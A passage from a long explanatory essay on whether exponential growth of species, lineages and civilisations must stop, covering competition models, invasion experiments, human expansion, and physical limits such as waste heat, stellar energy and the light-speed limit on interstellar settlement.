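With k at 3/4, the value Hatton's team estimated from data, the doubling time itself doubles whenever the population becomes 16 times as large. According to ICTP's *Biodiversity Promotes Stability*, the researchers supported the model with 60 years of data on insects, fish, mammals and other species.

Growth of this kind favours rare species. Growth per individual is r/N^(1/4), so a species reduced to a sixteenth of its former population grows twice as fast per individual. Adding competitors makes each species rarer, which strengthens its tendency to recover and weakens its effect on the rest. In this model, communities therefore become more stable as species are added, and competition never eliminates a species.

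Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking sublinear growth*, a reply in the journal Oikos, object that the result depends on impossibly low population sizes. As a species' population approaches zero, its growth per individual becomes infinite. Suppose a population of one would grow at a rate of 1 per year, while competition causes 10 deaths per individual per year. The species should die out, but in the equation it survives at one ten-thousandth of an individual, where the growth rate reaches 10 and matches the death rate. Xue and Goldenfeld had found a similar flaw in the simple "kill the winner" equations.

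When Aguadé-Gorgorió and colleagues removed every species that fell below two individuals, adding competitors caused extinctions again, as in older models. The surviving species still formed a more stable community when the model started with more species, so part of Hatton's result stands. His team had also discussed such a threshold. The two teams disagree mainly about whether the model explains how so many species survive together.

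The result also depends on how competition changes with population density. Mazzarisi and Smerlak, two members of Hatton's team, worked out the general condition in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems* (2024). Diversity stabilises a community if the effects of species on each other grow faster with density than their effects on themselves, and destabilises it if they grow more slowly. If crowding slows competition in the same way as it slows growth, the benefit disappears. This could happen in a tumour, where cells both grow and compete mainly at the surface.

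It is also unclear why populations would grow the way they do in Hatton's model. Letten (2024), in *We need to talk about (sublinear) density dependence*, agrees that researchers have often seen growth per individual fall steeply at low density and more gently at high density. But standard models of animals sharing a food supply rarely produce this curve, usually only if the animals never get full and eat ever faster as food becomes more plentiful. Letten suggests exceptions, for example when food is always scarce, but finds very little evidence on how common they are.

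### Good and bad years in different places

A more recent model, from researchers at MIT, keeps growth per individual finite. In *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities*, Al-Hiyasat, Swartz and colleagues (2026) simulated many habitat patches, with individuals moving between them. Each species' growth rate fluctuated at random and independently in every patch, as it might with local weather. In one set of runs, 512 species restrained each other, on average, twice as strongly as they restrained themselves. By the rule for two species, most of them should have died out. All 512 survived when individuals could move between patches and the fluctuations were strong enough. Only a few survived when either the movement or the fluctuations were removed.

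A species that is rare in most patches is briefly common in a few, and migrants from those patches keep it from dying out elsewhere. When individuals move slowly between patches, fluctuations of about 10% in the growth rate are enough to maintain diversity. Faster movement makes populations in different patches rise and fall together, so larger fluctuations are needed to keep the patches different. Chance births and deaths in tiny populations destroyed diversity in Xue and Goldenfeld's simulation. The random events here are instead good and bad periods that affect all the members of a species in a patch.

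The number of species that can persist depends on the number of patches. In the simulations, 16 patches supported about a hundred species. The main results assume that all species have the same basic growth rate and move equally fast. In preliminary runs where growth rates differed, some species died out despite strong fluctuations, so the model does not rule out one species taking over if it has a large advantage in every patch.

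Al-Hiyasat and colleagues also added new species to established communities. Without fluctuations, most newcomers failed, and the rest usually replaced a resident. With strong fluctuations, every newcomer succeeded and the residents hardly changed. Such a community is completely open to invasion, contrary to Elton's prediction, yet no species takes it over. Whether newcomers can establish themselves is therefore only indirect evidence of whether one could become dominant.

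### Do diverse places resist invaders?

Experiments on small plots often support Elton. Ecologists in Germany planted three species of goldenrod, one native and two introduced, in 80 plots with different numbers of plant species. Jena Experiment's *New publication from Roscher in NeoBiota* reports that the introduced species had a smaller competitive advantage over the native one in more diverse plots.

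Surveys of larger areas tend to show the reverse. Thomas Stohlgren and colleagues found that parts of the United States with more native plant species generally had more introduced ones too. Fertile soil and varied terrain suit both. Jonathan Levine found that the most diverse patches of plants along a Californian river also contained the most invaders. But when he changed the number of species in a patch himself, more diverse patches resisted invaders better. In the natural patches, other factors, such as a larger supply of seeds, outweighed this resistance.

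In 2004 Levine, Peter Adler and Stephanie Yelenik combined the results of many experiments on plant invasions. Competitors, diversity and plant-eating animals all made invaders less successful, but seldom kept them out completely. They were better at limiting how common invaders became after arriving, which is more relevant to whether one species takes over. A newer meta-analysis, *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (2026), stresses that resistance changes over time and depends on its cause and on how researchers measure an invader's performance.

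Bacteria allow more controlled tests. *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities* (2025) describes an experiment by Hu, Barbier and colleagues in Jeff Gore's laboratory at MIT. They assembled 17 communities, each from 20 species drawn from a collection of 80. Every day they moved a small part of each culture into fresh food and added a few cells of the original species. On day six they began to add an outside species as well. By day 12 only 7% of the invaders had established themselves. Invaders succeeded in 13% of tests where six to nine of the original species had survived, but in only 3% where two to five had.

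This is the opposite of what Elton predicted, and the team traced it to fluctuations. In eight communities, the numbers of each species kept rising and falling. These communities had about twice as many surviving species as the stable ones, and eight of 61 invasion attempts succeeded in them, compared with one of 60 in the stable communities. Fluctuations may give a newcomer temporary openings. With only nine successes, the size of the difference is uncertain.

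The team then varied the strength of competition and the starting number of species. Richer food strengthened competition, partly because the bacteria changed the acidity of the liquid more.

| Species at the start | Competition | Successful invasions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | weak | 85% |
| 20 | weak | 56% |
| 20 | strong | 7% |

Starting with more species made invasion harder, as Elton expected. Weaker competition made invasion easier, even though it also let more of the original species survive. A diverse community can therefore have either high or low resistance to invasion, depending on what produced the diversity. The share of the original species that survived predicted invasion success better than diversity did. If 5 of 20 survive, a random newcomer should have roughly a one-in-four chance of invading. Under strong competition the chance was lower, which suggests that the residents benefited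 from having arrived first.

These experiments measured whether an invader survived, counting it as successful if it made up as little as 0.08% of the community. Some invaders still had large effects. After a successful invasion, the list of surviving species differed from that in uninvaded communities by 53% under strong competition and 39% under weak competition. Levine told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such fast fluctuations matter much in forests and grasslands, where many plants live for decades, though they could matter for insects or plankton.

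Resident species can also stop an invader's moving front. Ye, Shalev and Ratzke (2025), in *Biotic resistance predictably shifts microbial invasion regimes*, filled four small wells in a row with an invading bacterium and the next eight with residents. Each day they moved some of the bacteria to neighbouring wells and gave all of them fresh food. Depending on how many they moved and how strongly the residents resisted, the front advanced steadily, advanced in bursts or stayed in place for all ten days. It stalled when the residents could suppress a small group of invaders but not a large one. This works like a strong Allee effect, except that the threshold comes from rivals rather than from a shortage of mates. Moving more invaders each day restarted the front.

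Stopping the front did not require diversity. In one version of the experiment, a single resident species stopped it by making the liquid too acidic for the invader. In another, the invader was the pathogen *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the most resistant of four communities consisted of other *Pseudomonas* strains. A few residents that strongly affect the invader may be a better defence than many that don't.

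### Rivals have to arrive first

All these forms of resistance come from species that are already present, but on empty ground the expanding species has the head start. In experiments that restored vegetation from seed, giving native plants a head start could cut the performance of invasive ones by more than half, whereas sowing natives that resembled the invaders had no significant effect overall.

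Rivals may then evolve from the first arrivals. Darwin's finches descend from a single species that reached the Galápagos Islands around two million years ago. It has since split into more than a dozen species that differ in their beaks and diets. No single species has taken over the islands, but the founders' descendants live throughout them. The new strains in Xue and Goldenfeld's model also arise as mutants of existing strains.

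Whether diversity supports the strong claim therefore depends on what counts as one system. Diversity often makes it harder for a single species to occupy everywhere it could reach, though a few lineages have become dominant anyway. It gives much less reason to expect places to stay empty, because the competitors that keep a species out of a place live there themselves. Settlers on a lifeless planet would find no competitors already living there, even if their own descendants later became as varied as the finches.

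## Has any lineage escaped the usual limits?

Organisms from bacteria to whales use nearly the same genetic code and build proteins with the same kind of molecular machine, which is strong evidence that all known life descends from a single ancestral population. Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this population lived about 4.2 billion years ago. Its descendants now occupy almost every place on Earth that has liquid water and a source of energy. Like Darwin's finches, they diversified as they filled the space they could reach.

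Common descent doesn't prove that this population outcompeted its rivals. If a village stays the same size and a few surnames die out by chance each generation, only one surname will eventually be left, even if no family had an advantage. Moody's team concluded that the ancestral population lived alongside other microbes, whose lines later died out. Competition, catastrophe or chance may have eliminated them.

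### The bacteria that changed the air

Cyanobacteria escaped a limit that had held back earlier life. That limit was probably energy, according to Stüeken (2025) in *Exploring productivity hotspots in the Precambrian biosphere*. Early microbes lived on chemicals such as hydrogen and dissolved iron, and life may have been at least two to eight times as productive in volcanic basins, where hot springs supplied both. Cyanobacteria used sunlight to split water, which is far more plentiful, and became the first organisms to release oxygen in large amounts. Nutrients then replaced energy as the main limit, as expected from Liebig's law.

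The oxygen took a long time to build up. *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* (Kasting and Ji, 2025) reviews chemical traces in ancient rocks which suggest that some microbes were making oxygen by 3 billion years ago and that production increased about 2.7 billion years ago. Yet the air held less than a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen until the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago.

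Slow reproduction can't explain this delay. The oceans now contain roughly 3 × 10²⁷ cells of *Prochlorococcus*, the most common cyanobacterium, and a single cell that divided once a day without losses would have that many descendants in about three months. The oxygen built up slowly because it reacted with other gases, and these reactions were fast before an ozone layer formed. It is still unclear what set the length of the delay. *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) describes a computer model in which the delay was longer when oxygen production began earlier.

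Kasting and Ji think oxygen rose to about 10% of its present level, while *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* gives about half that. Oxygen probably destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, which may have set off ice ages that reached almost to the equator. Many microbes had no protection against oxygen, and *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* describes a common view that large numbers of them died out. Nobody can count the losses, because microbes leave few fossils.

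Gause's yeast stopped growing in its own alcohol, but cyanobacteria survived their waste product, oxygen, even though it disables the enzyme they need to take nitrogen from the air. *Spermatophyta Molecular Clock* recounts how some cyanobacteria later moved into the cells of other organisms and became chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis. Every tree and seaweed therefore relies on descendants of cyanobacteria to capture energy from sunlight.

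### Species, lineage or biosphere

The strong claim is that growth ends well before one system fills all it could reach. Whether cyanobacteria are a counterexample depends on what counts as the system. No single species has spread everywhere. *Prochlorococcus* dominates warm, nutrient-poor seas but is absent from polar waters and from land. The whole lineage, including chloroplasts, lives almost everywhere that has light, water and nutrients. The biosphere, meaning all living things together, extends further, to dark sea floors and rock kilometres underground.

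The biosphere covers the Earth but uses little of its sunlight. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) estimate that life captures around 5% and attribute the low share to shortages of fresh water, phosphorus and nitrogen. Common estimates are much lower, with photosynthesis storing about 130 trillion watts, less than 0.2% of the sunlight that reaches the surface. Life has therefore stopped far short of using all the available energy, though plants can't use the sunlight that falls on a desert unless they have water.

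The lineage is the most useful level to consider for expansion through space. Settlers could still reach Earth after a million years of travel even if they had become a different species with different customs. Limits on growth could explain an empty galaxy only if they stopped whole lineages from expanding, and there is much less evidence of that in the history of life than of single species stopping.

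### Is there a ceiling on the number of species?

A lineage spreads partly by splitting into species that suit different places. In 2015 two pairs of biologists debated whether this splitting has a limit. Daniel Rabosky and Allen Hurlbert argued that the number of species on continents is at or near its limit. As species accumulate, each has fewer resources and a smaller population, so extinctions become more frequent until they balance the formation of new species. Storch and Okie (2019), in *The carrying capacity for species richness*, treat the number of species at this balance as a carrying capacity, a level to which the number tends to return.

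Several patterns seem to support a limit on the number of species. Regions with more plant growth generally have more species. In the evolutionary trees of many groups, branching slows towards the present. The palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski fitted a three-phase logistic model to the fossil record of marine animals.

*Species Diversity Is Dynamic and Unbounded at Local and Continental Scales* (Harmon and Harrison, 2015) disputes all of this evidence. Trees can show a false slowdown if biologists overlook species that separated recently, and many trees combine species from distant regions that never compete. After correcting the marine fossils for uneven sampling, John Alroy found little or no support for a ceiling. Harmon and Harrison's most striking evidence comes from California, which gained more than 1,000 introduced plant species in two centuries and lost only 28 native ones. They say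 they would accept a limit if, among other things, invasions usually eliminated as many resident species as they added.

The Californian figures show that the state had room for more plant species, at least for a time. But two centuries may be too short for slow extinctions to show up, and a European grass that settles in California does not increase the number of species in the world. Rabosky and Hurlbert, who argue for a limit, allow it to change over time, which makes their view hard to refute. *The Equilibrium Theory of Biodiversity Dynamics* (2025) has since used data on trees to develop the case for an equilibrium in species numbers.

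The fossil record of land animals may also fail to show whether any lineage has escaped the usual limits. Standish (2002), in *Diversity Evolution*, reports Michael Benton's conclusion that the diversity of land animals has grown exponentially since they colonised land. Growth of 3% per million years would turn one species into about 10 million over 540 million years, while growth of 5% would produce hundreds of billions. At the slower rate, diversity could have a ceiling that has not yet had a visible effect.

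Even a ceiling on the number of species would give little support to the strong claim, because it would limit how many kinds of organism share a continent without limiting how much of the continent they occupy.

### One species on every continent

Humans are a harder case for the strong claim, because they spread across the world without splitting into new species. The anthropologist Finney (1985) attributes this to culture in *Exponential Expansion*, an assessment of whether humanity is bound for the stars. Fire, clothing and shelter let a tropical animal live in cold country. *Homo sapiens* left Africa and reached every continent except Antarctica, mostly on foot, though getting to Australia required rafts or boats. Diversity among human species did not prevent *Homo sapiens* from taking over the entire range of Neanderthals and the others, which disappeared but left a small share of their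 DNA in people alive today.

Roughly 4 million people were alive when farming began about 11,000 years ago, according to *Circling the drain*. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* puts the human population at about 600 million in 1700 and more than 8 billion in 2023. On average, the population doubled about every 1,500 years before 1700 and about every 86 years afterwards. The doubling time of a logistic population with a fixed carrying capacity can't shorten like this.

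Farming raised the human carrying capacity by replacing wild plants with crops that people could eat. Industry raised it again, most clearly by relieving a shortage of nitrogen. Since the early twentieth century, factories have used energy from fossil fuels to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, which by common estimates now feeds almost half of humanity. Medicine and sanitation also sped up population growth by reducing deaths.

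*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and domesticated mammals together. People and their animals have since displaced wild mammals, whose total weight has fallen to about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Much of that loss was at sea, where industrial hunting killed most of the great whales.

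The next table, in millions of tonnes, combines these estimates with older ones from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). It leaves out marine mammals.

| Time | Wild land mammals | Humans and domesticated mammals |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | close to 0 |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | less than 1 |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | 20 | 1,100 |

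The total mass of land mammals has risen about ninefold, so humans did more than take over the food of wild mammals. The early figures are rough, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who cite them often ignore this. But even if wild mammals once weighed three times as much as the table shows, the total would still have tripled.

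Today's figure for wild mammals is uncertain too. Santini and colleagues used local counts to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues object in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that this method implies unreasonably large populations. Using 55 million tonnes instead of 20 million would raise wild species' share of all mammal biomass, whales included, from about 5% to about 8%.

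These numbers also depend on the choice of system. Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans at 36%, so humans dominate together with their livestock rather than alone, and only among large animals. Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that humans account for about 0.01% of the carbon in living things, and that bacteria contain more than 1,000 times as much. The human population may also peak soon, because of falling birth rates rather than hunger.

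### Migrations that stopped

Finney accepted that humans as a whole had kept expanding, but he pointed out that "No specific migration has ever gone unchecked." Each had stopped because of ecological barriers, a lack of new technology, fading interest or resistance from people already living in the area. His main examples come from sea voyages.

The Polynesians sailed to remote Pacific islands with taro, bananas and other crops, and lived on fish, birds and wild plants until the first harvest. They multiplied quickly while land was plentiful. Once an island became crowded, they farmed it more intensively and restricted births, sometimes by killing infants. Elsewhere, famine, war or expulsion reduced the population. The settlers of some small islands, including Pitcairn, died out or left. By the time Captain Cook reached Hawaii in 1778, its people had apparently given up long voyages.

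This supports the strong claim less than it seems to, because by then the Polynesians had settled almost every habitable island between Hawaii, New Zealand and Easter Island and had run out of empty ones. An earlier pause is better evidence. Their ancestors reached Tonga and Samoa by about 800 BC and then went no farther east for some 1,800 years. Archaeologists disagree about whether wide gaps between islands, contrary winds or inadequate canoes held them back. When the voyages resumed, settlers reached most of the remaining islands within about three centuries.

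Easter Island, Finney's most dramatic example, did lose its forest, but recent work has found no sign that its population crashed before Europeans came. Finney wrote that settlers arrived around AD 500, grew to perhaps 8,000 to 10,000, cut down the forest, and then lost most of their number to war and famine. Radiocarbon dates now put the settlement at around 1200. Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A collapse in the seventeenth century should have left a clear mark in their DNA, but the data fit a small founding group that grew steadily until the 1860s.

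Archaeological evidence also suggests that the population levelled off near a low carrying capacity instead of overshooting a high one. Dylan Davis and colleagues (2024) used satellite images to map the stone-covered gardens where the islanders grew much of their food. They found 0.76 square kilometres of gardens, compared with earlier estimates of 4 to 21. Together with seafood and other crops, the gardens could have supported about 3,000 people, close to the number that the first European visitors reported. The population did crash in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took many of the islanders and smallpox killed many others. Only about 110 were left in 1877. Finney was right, however, that without large trees the islanders could no longer build ocean-going canoes.

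Finney also asked why the Polynesians never seemed to have colonised the Americas. Genetic evidence now shows that they at least met Native Americans. Alexander Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) compared DNA from 807 people and dated the first contact to about 1200. Moreno-Mayar's team found that about 10% of the Easter Islanders' ancestry was Native American, from mixing between about 1250 and 1430. DNA can't show who made the crossing, but the Polynesians had the boats and the experience. Nobody has found a Polynesian colony on the mainland. Finney suspected that the people already living there would have killed, repelled or absorbed any voyagers who landed, and that is still plausible.

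Finney's other main case is China under the Ming dynasty. Between 1405 and the 1430s, Admiral Zheng He led enormous fleets as far as East Africa. The court then abandoned the voyages, and by 1500 building a seagoing ship with more than two masts was punishable by death. Finney concluded that technology without motivation is not enough. That is a fair lesson about one government, but people continued to expand across the oceans without the Ming court. Chinese merchants kept trading and settling in South-East Asia, often illegally, and Portuguese ships reached India in 1498.

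A species can therefore keep spreading even if every migration stops. Suppose each colony has a 60% chance of founding two more and a 40% chance of founding none, and there is always somewhere to go. The line from a single colony has a two-in-three chance of dying out. If ten colonies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is less than 2%. Finney likewise wrote that the front would keep moving as long as at least one group continued to found colonies, but he declined to bet on how far it would go.

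Antarctica may be better evidence for the strong claim than any of his cases. People have spent winters there since the end of the nineteenth century, yet it has no permanent population. About 1,000 people stay through the winter at research stations and depend on food brought in by ship and aircraft. Heated greenhouses might make a self-supporting town possible, but nobody has found a good enough reason to build one.

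### Does intelligence remove the limits?

Wright and colleagues argue that a species capable of space travel would escape the limits that hold back other organisms. They define intelligent life as "life that can overcome local resource limitations through the application of energy". A barnacle has to wait for food to drift past, while a whale can use energy to hunt for more. Humans can use energy to desalinate seawater and fertilise poor soil. They argue that energy is the only resource whose scarcity would limit a spacefaring species in practice.

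If intelligence is defined this way, intelligent life overcomes shortages by definition, so the argument can't show that any real species will keep doing so. Wright and colleagues admit that the definition is loose, since a grove of trees that spreads over a hillside to catch more sunlight might satisfy it. They use it to describe the kind of life their search for waste heat could detect. Whether such life exists, and whether humans are an example, are questions of fact.

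Human history supports part of the argument. Nitrogen fertiliser is a clear case of using energy to relieve a shortage, but other substitutions take much more energy. Growing a tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 cubic metres of water. Desalinating that much seawater takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, nearly as much as the roughly 4,000 kilowatt-hours of food energy in the wheat. Few wheat farmers could afford to replace rain with desalinated water.

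The definition also covers only resources, but enemies and behaviour can end growth too. Birth rates have fallen furthest in countries that use a lot of energy. Wright and colleagues accept that the Earth's population may soon stabilise for social reasons, but they doubt that we can infer much from this about a species expanding into space.

Some researchers compare settling the galaxy with the first human migrations out of Africa. Individual tribes could run short of food or die out, but the number of tribes kept growing as long as there was new land within walking distance. This is a good reason not to infer the fate of a whole lineage from the failure of single groups. It is weaker evidence that space is habitable, because each new valley already had air, water, plants and game. Even the Polynesians relied on fish and birds while their first crops grew. Settlers on a lifeless planet would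 have to bring or make all of these before they could begin to multiply.

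## What physical ceilings would a technological civilisation meet?

Wright and colleagues argue that energy is the only resource that limits a spacefaring species in practice. If they are right, the physical limits on energy use determine how long such a species could keep growing exponentially. It would meet the first of these limits before leaving its home planet, even if its energy were free and caused no pollution.

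### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use soon turns into heat. A car engine warms the air directly, and the energy that moves the car becomes heat in the brakes, the tyres and the air it pushes aside. Light from a lamp warms the walls that absorb it. An efficient machine does more with each unit of energy, but it can't destroy that energy, which still ends up as heat.

In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2025) calculated how this heat would affect a planet if energy use kept growing. Human activity now releases about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface. The planet absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, and the greenhouse gases people have added to the air contribute another 2.7 watts of warming. Waste heat therefore has almost no effect on the global climate today.

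A warm object radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat adds Q watts per square metre to the absorbed sunlight, the Earth has to warm until it radiates the extra heat away. Starting from an average surface temperature T₀ of 288 kelvin (15 °C), the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

For industrial regions that release 1.2 watts per square metre, the simple formula gives 0.36 °C. Detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so the formula's estimate is somewhat low but close.

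Balbi and Lingam considered two danger levels. The first is a rapid warming of about 6 °C, which ecological simulations suggest could be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. The second is about 42 °C, at which so much water vapour would rise into the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its oceans to space. By the formula, these levels correspond to about 520 and 4,400 times present energy use. If energy use grows by 1% a year from today, it will reach them in about 630 and 840 years. Balbi and Lingam's estimate of roughly 1,000 years agrees with 1% growth counted from 1800, which would take about 970 and 1,180 years, but energy use has grown faster than that, about 30-fold since 1800.

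Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, projected energy use from its historical growth rates of 2.6% a year from 1850 to 2015 and 2.0% from 1975. They took 12 °C of warming as roughly the most that people could survive across the planet. Waste heat alone would cause that much by 2290 at the higher rate and by 2370 at the lower one. They also drew a logistic curve that levels off at about three times present energy use, which fitted the record adequately too and never came near the heat limit. They chose that ceiling arbitrarily, but because both curves fit, we can't tell from the record where growth in energy use will level off, just as we can't tell from an early count of bacteria in broth.

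Solar power causes less extra heating, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would have reflected but dark panels absorb. With perfect panels, this heat would equal about 30% of the power they supply. At 1% growth, using solar power would postpone a given amount of warming by only about 120 years. Panels that covered the whole planet and wasted nothing would supply about 8,600 times present energy use, and at the same growth rate demand would pass that level in about 910 years.

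### Ways round the heat limit

A civilisation could offset its waste heat by letting in less sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, building sunshades in space, and moving the planet into a wider orbit. These measures would all leave less light for solar panels and crops, and they can't offset more heat than the Sun supplies. Blocking all sunlight would offset 238 watts per square metre, a level that waste heat growing at 1% a year would reach in about 870 years.

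If energy use grew by only 0.1% a year, a civilisation would reach the first danger level after 6,300 years instead of 630. To stay below that level for good, it would eventually have to stop increasing its energy use or find some way to get rid of the heat. Holding energy use steady need not end all progress, because more efficient technology can do more with the same energy. Balbi and Lingam also consider the possibility that a species ignores the limit and dies out.

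The remaining option is to use the energy somewhere else. Power stations and factories in orbit could radiate their heat into space, and on an uninhabited world the heat would harm nobody. This would have to begin long before people could live comfortably on other planets. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates that making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years with present technology, and that a chemical rocket would take about as long to reach a nearby star.

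A species confined to Earth would reach the first danger level while using only about 6% of the sunlight Earth receives, and less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The strong claim requires growth to end well before a species fills all it could reach. This case would meet that requirement only if the species could have moved its industry into space but did not. Otherwise, it would have reached the limit of its habitat.

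### From the Sun to the galaxy

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed classifying civilisations by how much power they use. In the version now common, a Type I civilisation uses about as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy. Kardashev calculated that if humanity's power use grew by 1% a year, it would need the Sun's whole output after about 3,200 years.

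Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, repeated the calculation from the present level of 633 exajoules a year, where an exajoule is a billion billion joules. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. The time to grow by a given factor is the natural logarithm of that factor divided by the growth rate, so the answer is

ln(1.9 × 10¹³) / 0.01 ≈ 3,060 years

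When demand grows exponentially, the time a reserve lasts increases only roughly with the logarithm of its size, so even a huge reserve adds little time. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to meet present energy demand for about 25 billion years. If demand grew by 1% a year, the deuterium would run out in about 1,930 years, long after the waste heat had become unbearable.

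To collect most of the Sun's light, a civilisation would have to surround the Sun with a vast swarm of orbiting solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. The collectors would still have to radiate waste heat, but they could spread it over an area hundreds of millions of times as large as the Earth's surface. Astronomers could look for this heat from far away.

The Milky Way gives off roughly 25 billion times as much light as the Sun. If a civilisation already used the Sun's whole output and its energy use grew 1% a year, it would need the whole galaxy's output after 2,400 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so the civilisation could not collect that energy in time. If it took 100,000 years to go from one star's output to the whole galaxy's, its energy use would grow by an average of only 0.024% a year and double about every 2,900 years.

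Faster growth would reach the limits sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin) note that electricity use by AI has recently grown by about 15% a year. If all energy use grew that fast, it would match the Sun's output in about 200 years. But the 15% figure comes from a young industry that used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and they expect higher power prices and more efficient hardware to slow its growth. Their calculation is better evidence that such growth must end soon than that anyone will build a Dyson sphere by the 2230s.

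### The light-speed limit

No signal or ship can travel faster than light, so exponential growth has to end before a civilisation fills the galaxy. The point at which this happens follows from the geometry of a sphere. Suppose that a civilisation's resources are proportional to the volume it occupies, and that this volume grows at a constant rate g. If R is the sphere's radius and v the speed of its edge, the volume is (4/3)πR³ and grows by 4πR²v each year. Dividing the second by the first gives

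g = 3v/R, or v = gR/3

The edge therefore has to move faster as the sphere gets larger. It reaches the speed of light, c, when

R = 3c/g

R is 300 light years at 1% growth and 150 light years at 2%. The limit is often called the "light cage", after a 2002 paper by Colin McInnes, though the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had published the calculation in 1975 and credited the idea to his colleague Frank Drake.

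The time a civilisation takes to reach this limit depends on what is growing. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, recounts that McInnes started with a sphere the size of the Earth and let its volume grow by 1% a year, so that it reached a radius of 300 light years in 8,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith started with present energy use, assumed that the civilisation would collect all the light from each star it reached, and arrived at 4,360 years for the same radius. Most of the difference arises because McInnes's sphere has to grow through a great deal of empty space.

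The table compares the times that 1% and 2% growth would take to reach each limit from present energy use.

| Limit | Years at 1% | Years at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | 630 | 310 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 42 °C | 840 | 420 |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 910 | 450 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,530 |
| The edge reaches the speed of light | 4,360 | 2,080 |
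| The galaxy's whole output | 5,450 | 2,730 |

The last row is impossible at either rate, because growth would reach the light-speed limit first. A sphere 300 light years in radius contains roughly 450,000 stars, about one in every 220,000 in the galaxy. Exponential growth at 1% would therefore end with almost the entire galaxy still unsettled.

Growth would end sooner with slower ships. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that the radius at which 1% growth must end shrinks in proportion to the ships' top speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, the radius is 30 light years, which includes only about 450 stars. At a hundredth, it is three light years. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a civilisation with ships that slow could not sustain 1% growth by settling other stars.

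The civilisation can still expand after it reaches the limit. If its edge keeps moving outward at the speed of light, its volume grows roughly as the cube of time. In the 300 years after the sphere reaches a radius of 300 light years, its volume grows eightfold, whereas 1% annual growth would have multiplied it by 20. After 700 years, the figures are 37 and about 1,100.

Self-replicating probes would go through the same change. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give an example in which probes travel at up to a tenth of the speed of light and multiply about 2.7-fold every 500 years. Their numbers grow exponentially at first, then with the cube of time once they can no longer reach new sites fast enough to sustain exponential growth. By the formula above, the change comes about 150 light years from home. Probes that copied themselves faster would reach this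 limit closer to home, and after that faster copying would not speed up their spread.

### Why emigration can't relieve crowding

*Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (von Hoerner, 1975) argues that no civilisation could solve overpopulation by settling other worlds. The world's population was then growing by 74 million a year, so about 200,000 people would have had to leave the Earth every day to keep it constant. The annual increase is still around 70 million, so the number would be nearly as high today.

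Von Hoerner also expected overcrowding to come too early for emigration to help. Populations start to grow rapidly once medicine reduces deaths, and he thought any civilisation would discover bacteria long before it could build starships. He was guessing about all civilisations from the history of one, and he admitted that he might be wrong.

He therefore also considered a civilisation with perfect technology, able to send any number of people at almost the speed of light. If its population grew by 2% a year, its settled region would have to expand at the speed of light once its radius reached 150 light years. He estimated that a sphere of that size contains 30,000 habitable planets. Filling them to the same density as the home planet would take about 500 years, after which the population would have to grow more slowly. A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would provide 560 million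 times the Earth's surface area, but 2% growth would fill it in about 1,000 years.

Von Hoerner's forecast for the Earth was less successful. He used a formula that an earlier paper had used to predict an infinite population on 13 November 2026. In this formula, the growth rate rises with population. He did not take the infinity literally, but expected some drastic change within a few decades. Instead, birth rates fell and growth slowed to less than 1% a year. Mullan and Haqq-Misra recalculated his light-speed limit with growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23%. They found that a growing population would reach the limit between 2900 and 3400, at a radius of about 230 to 330 light years. In forecasts where the population stops growing, it never reaches the limit.

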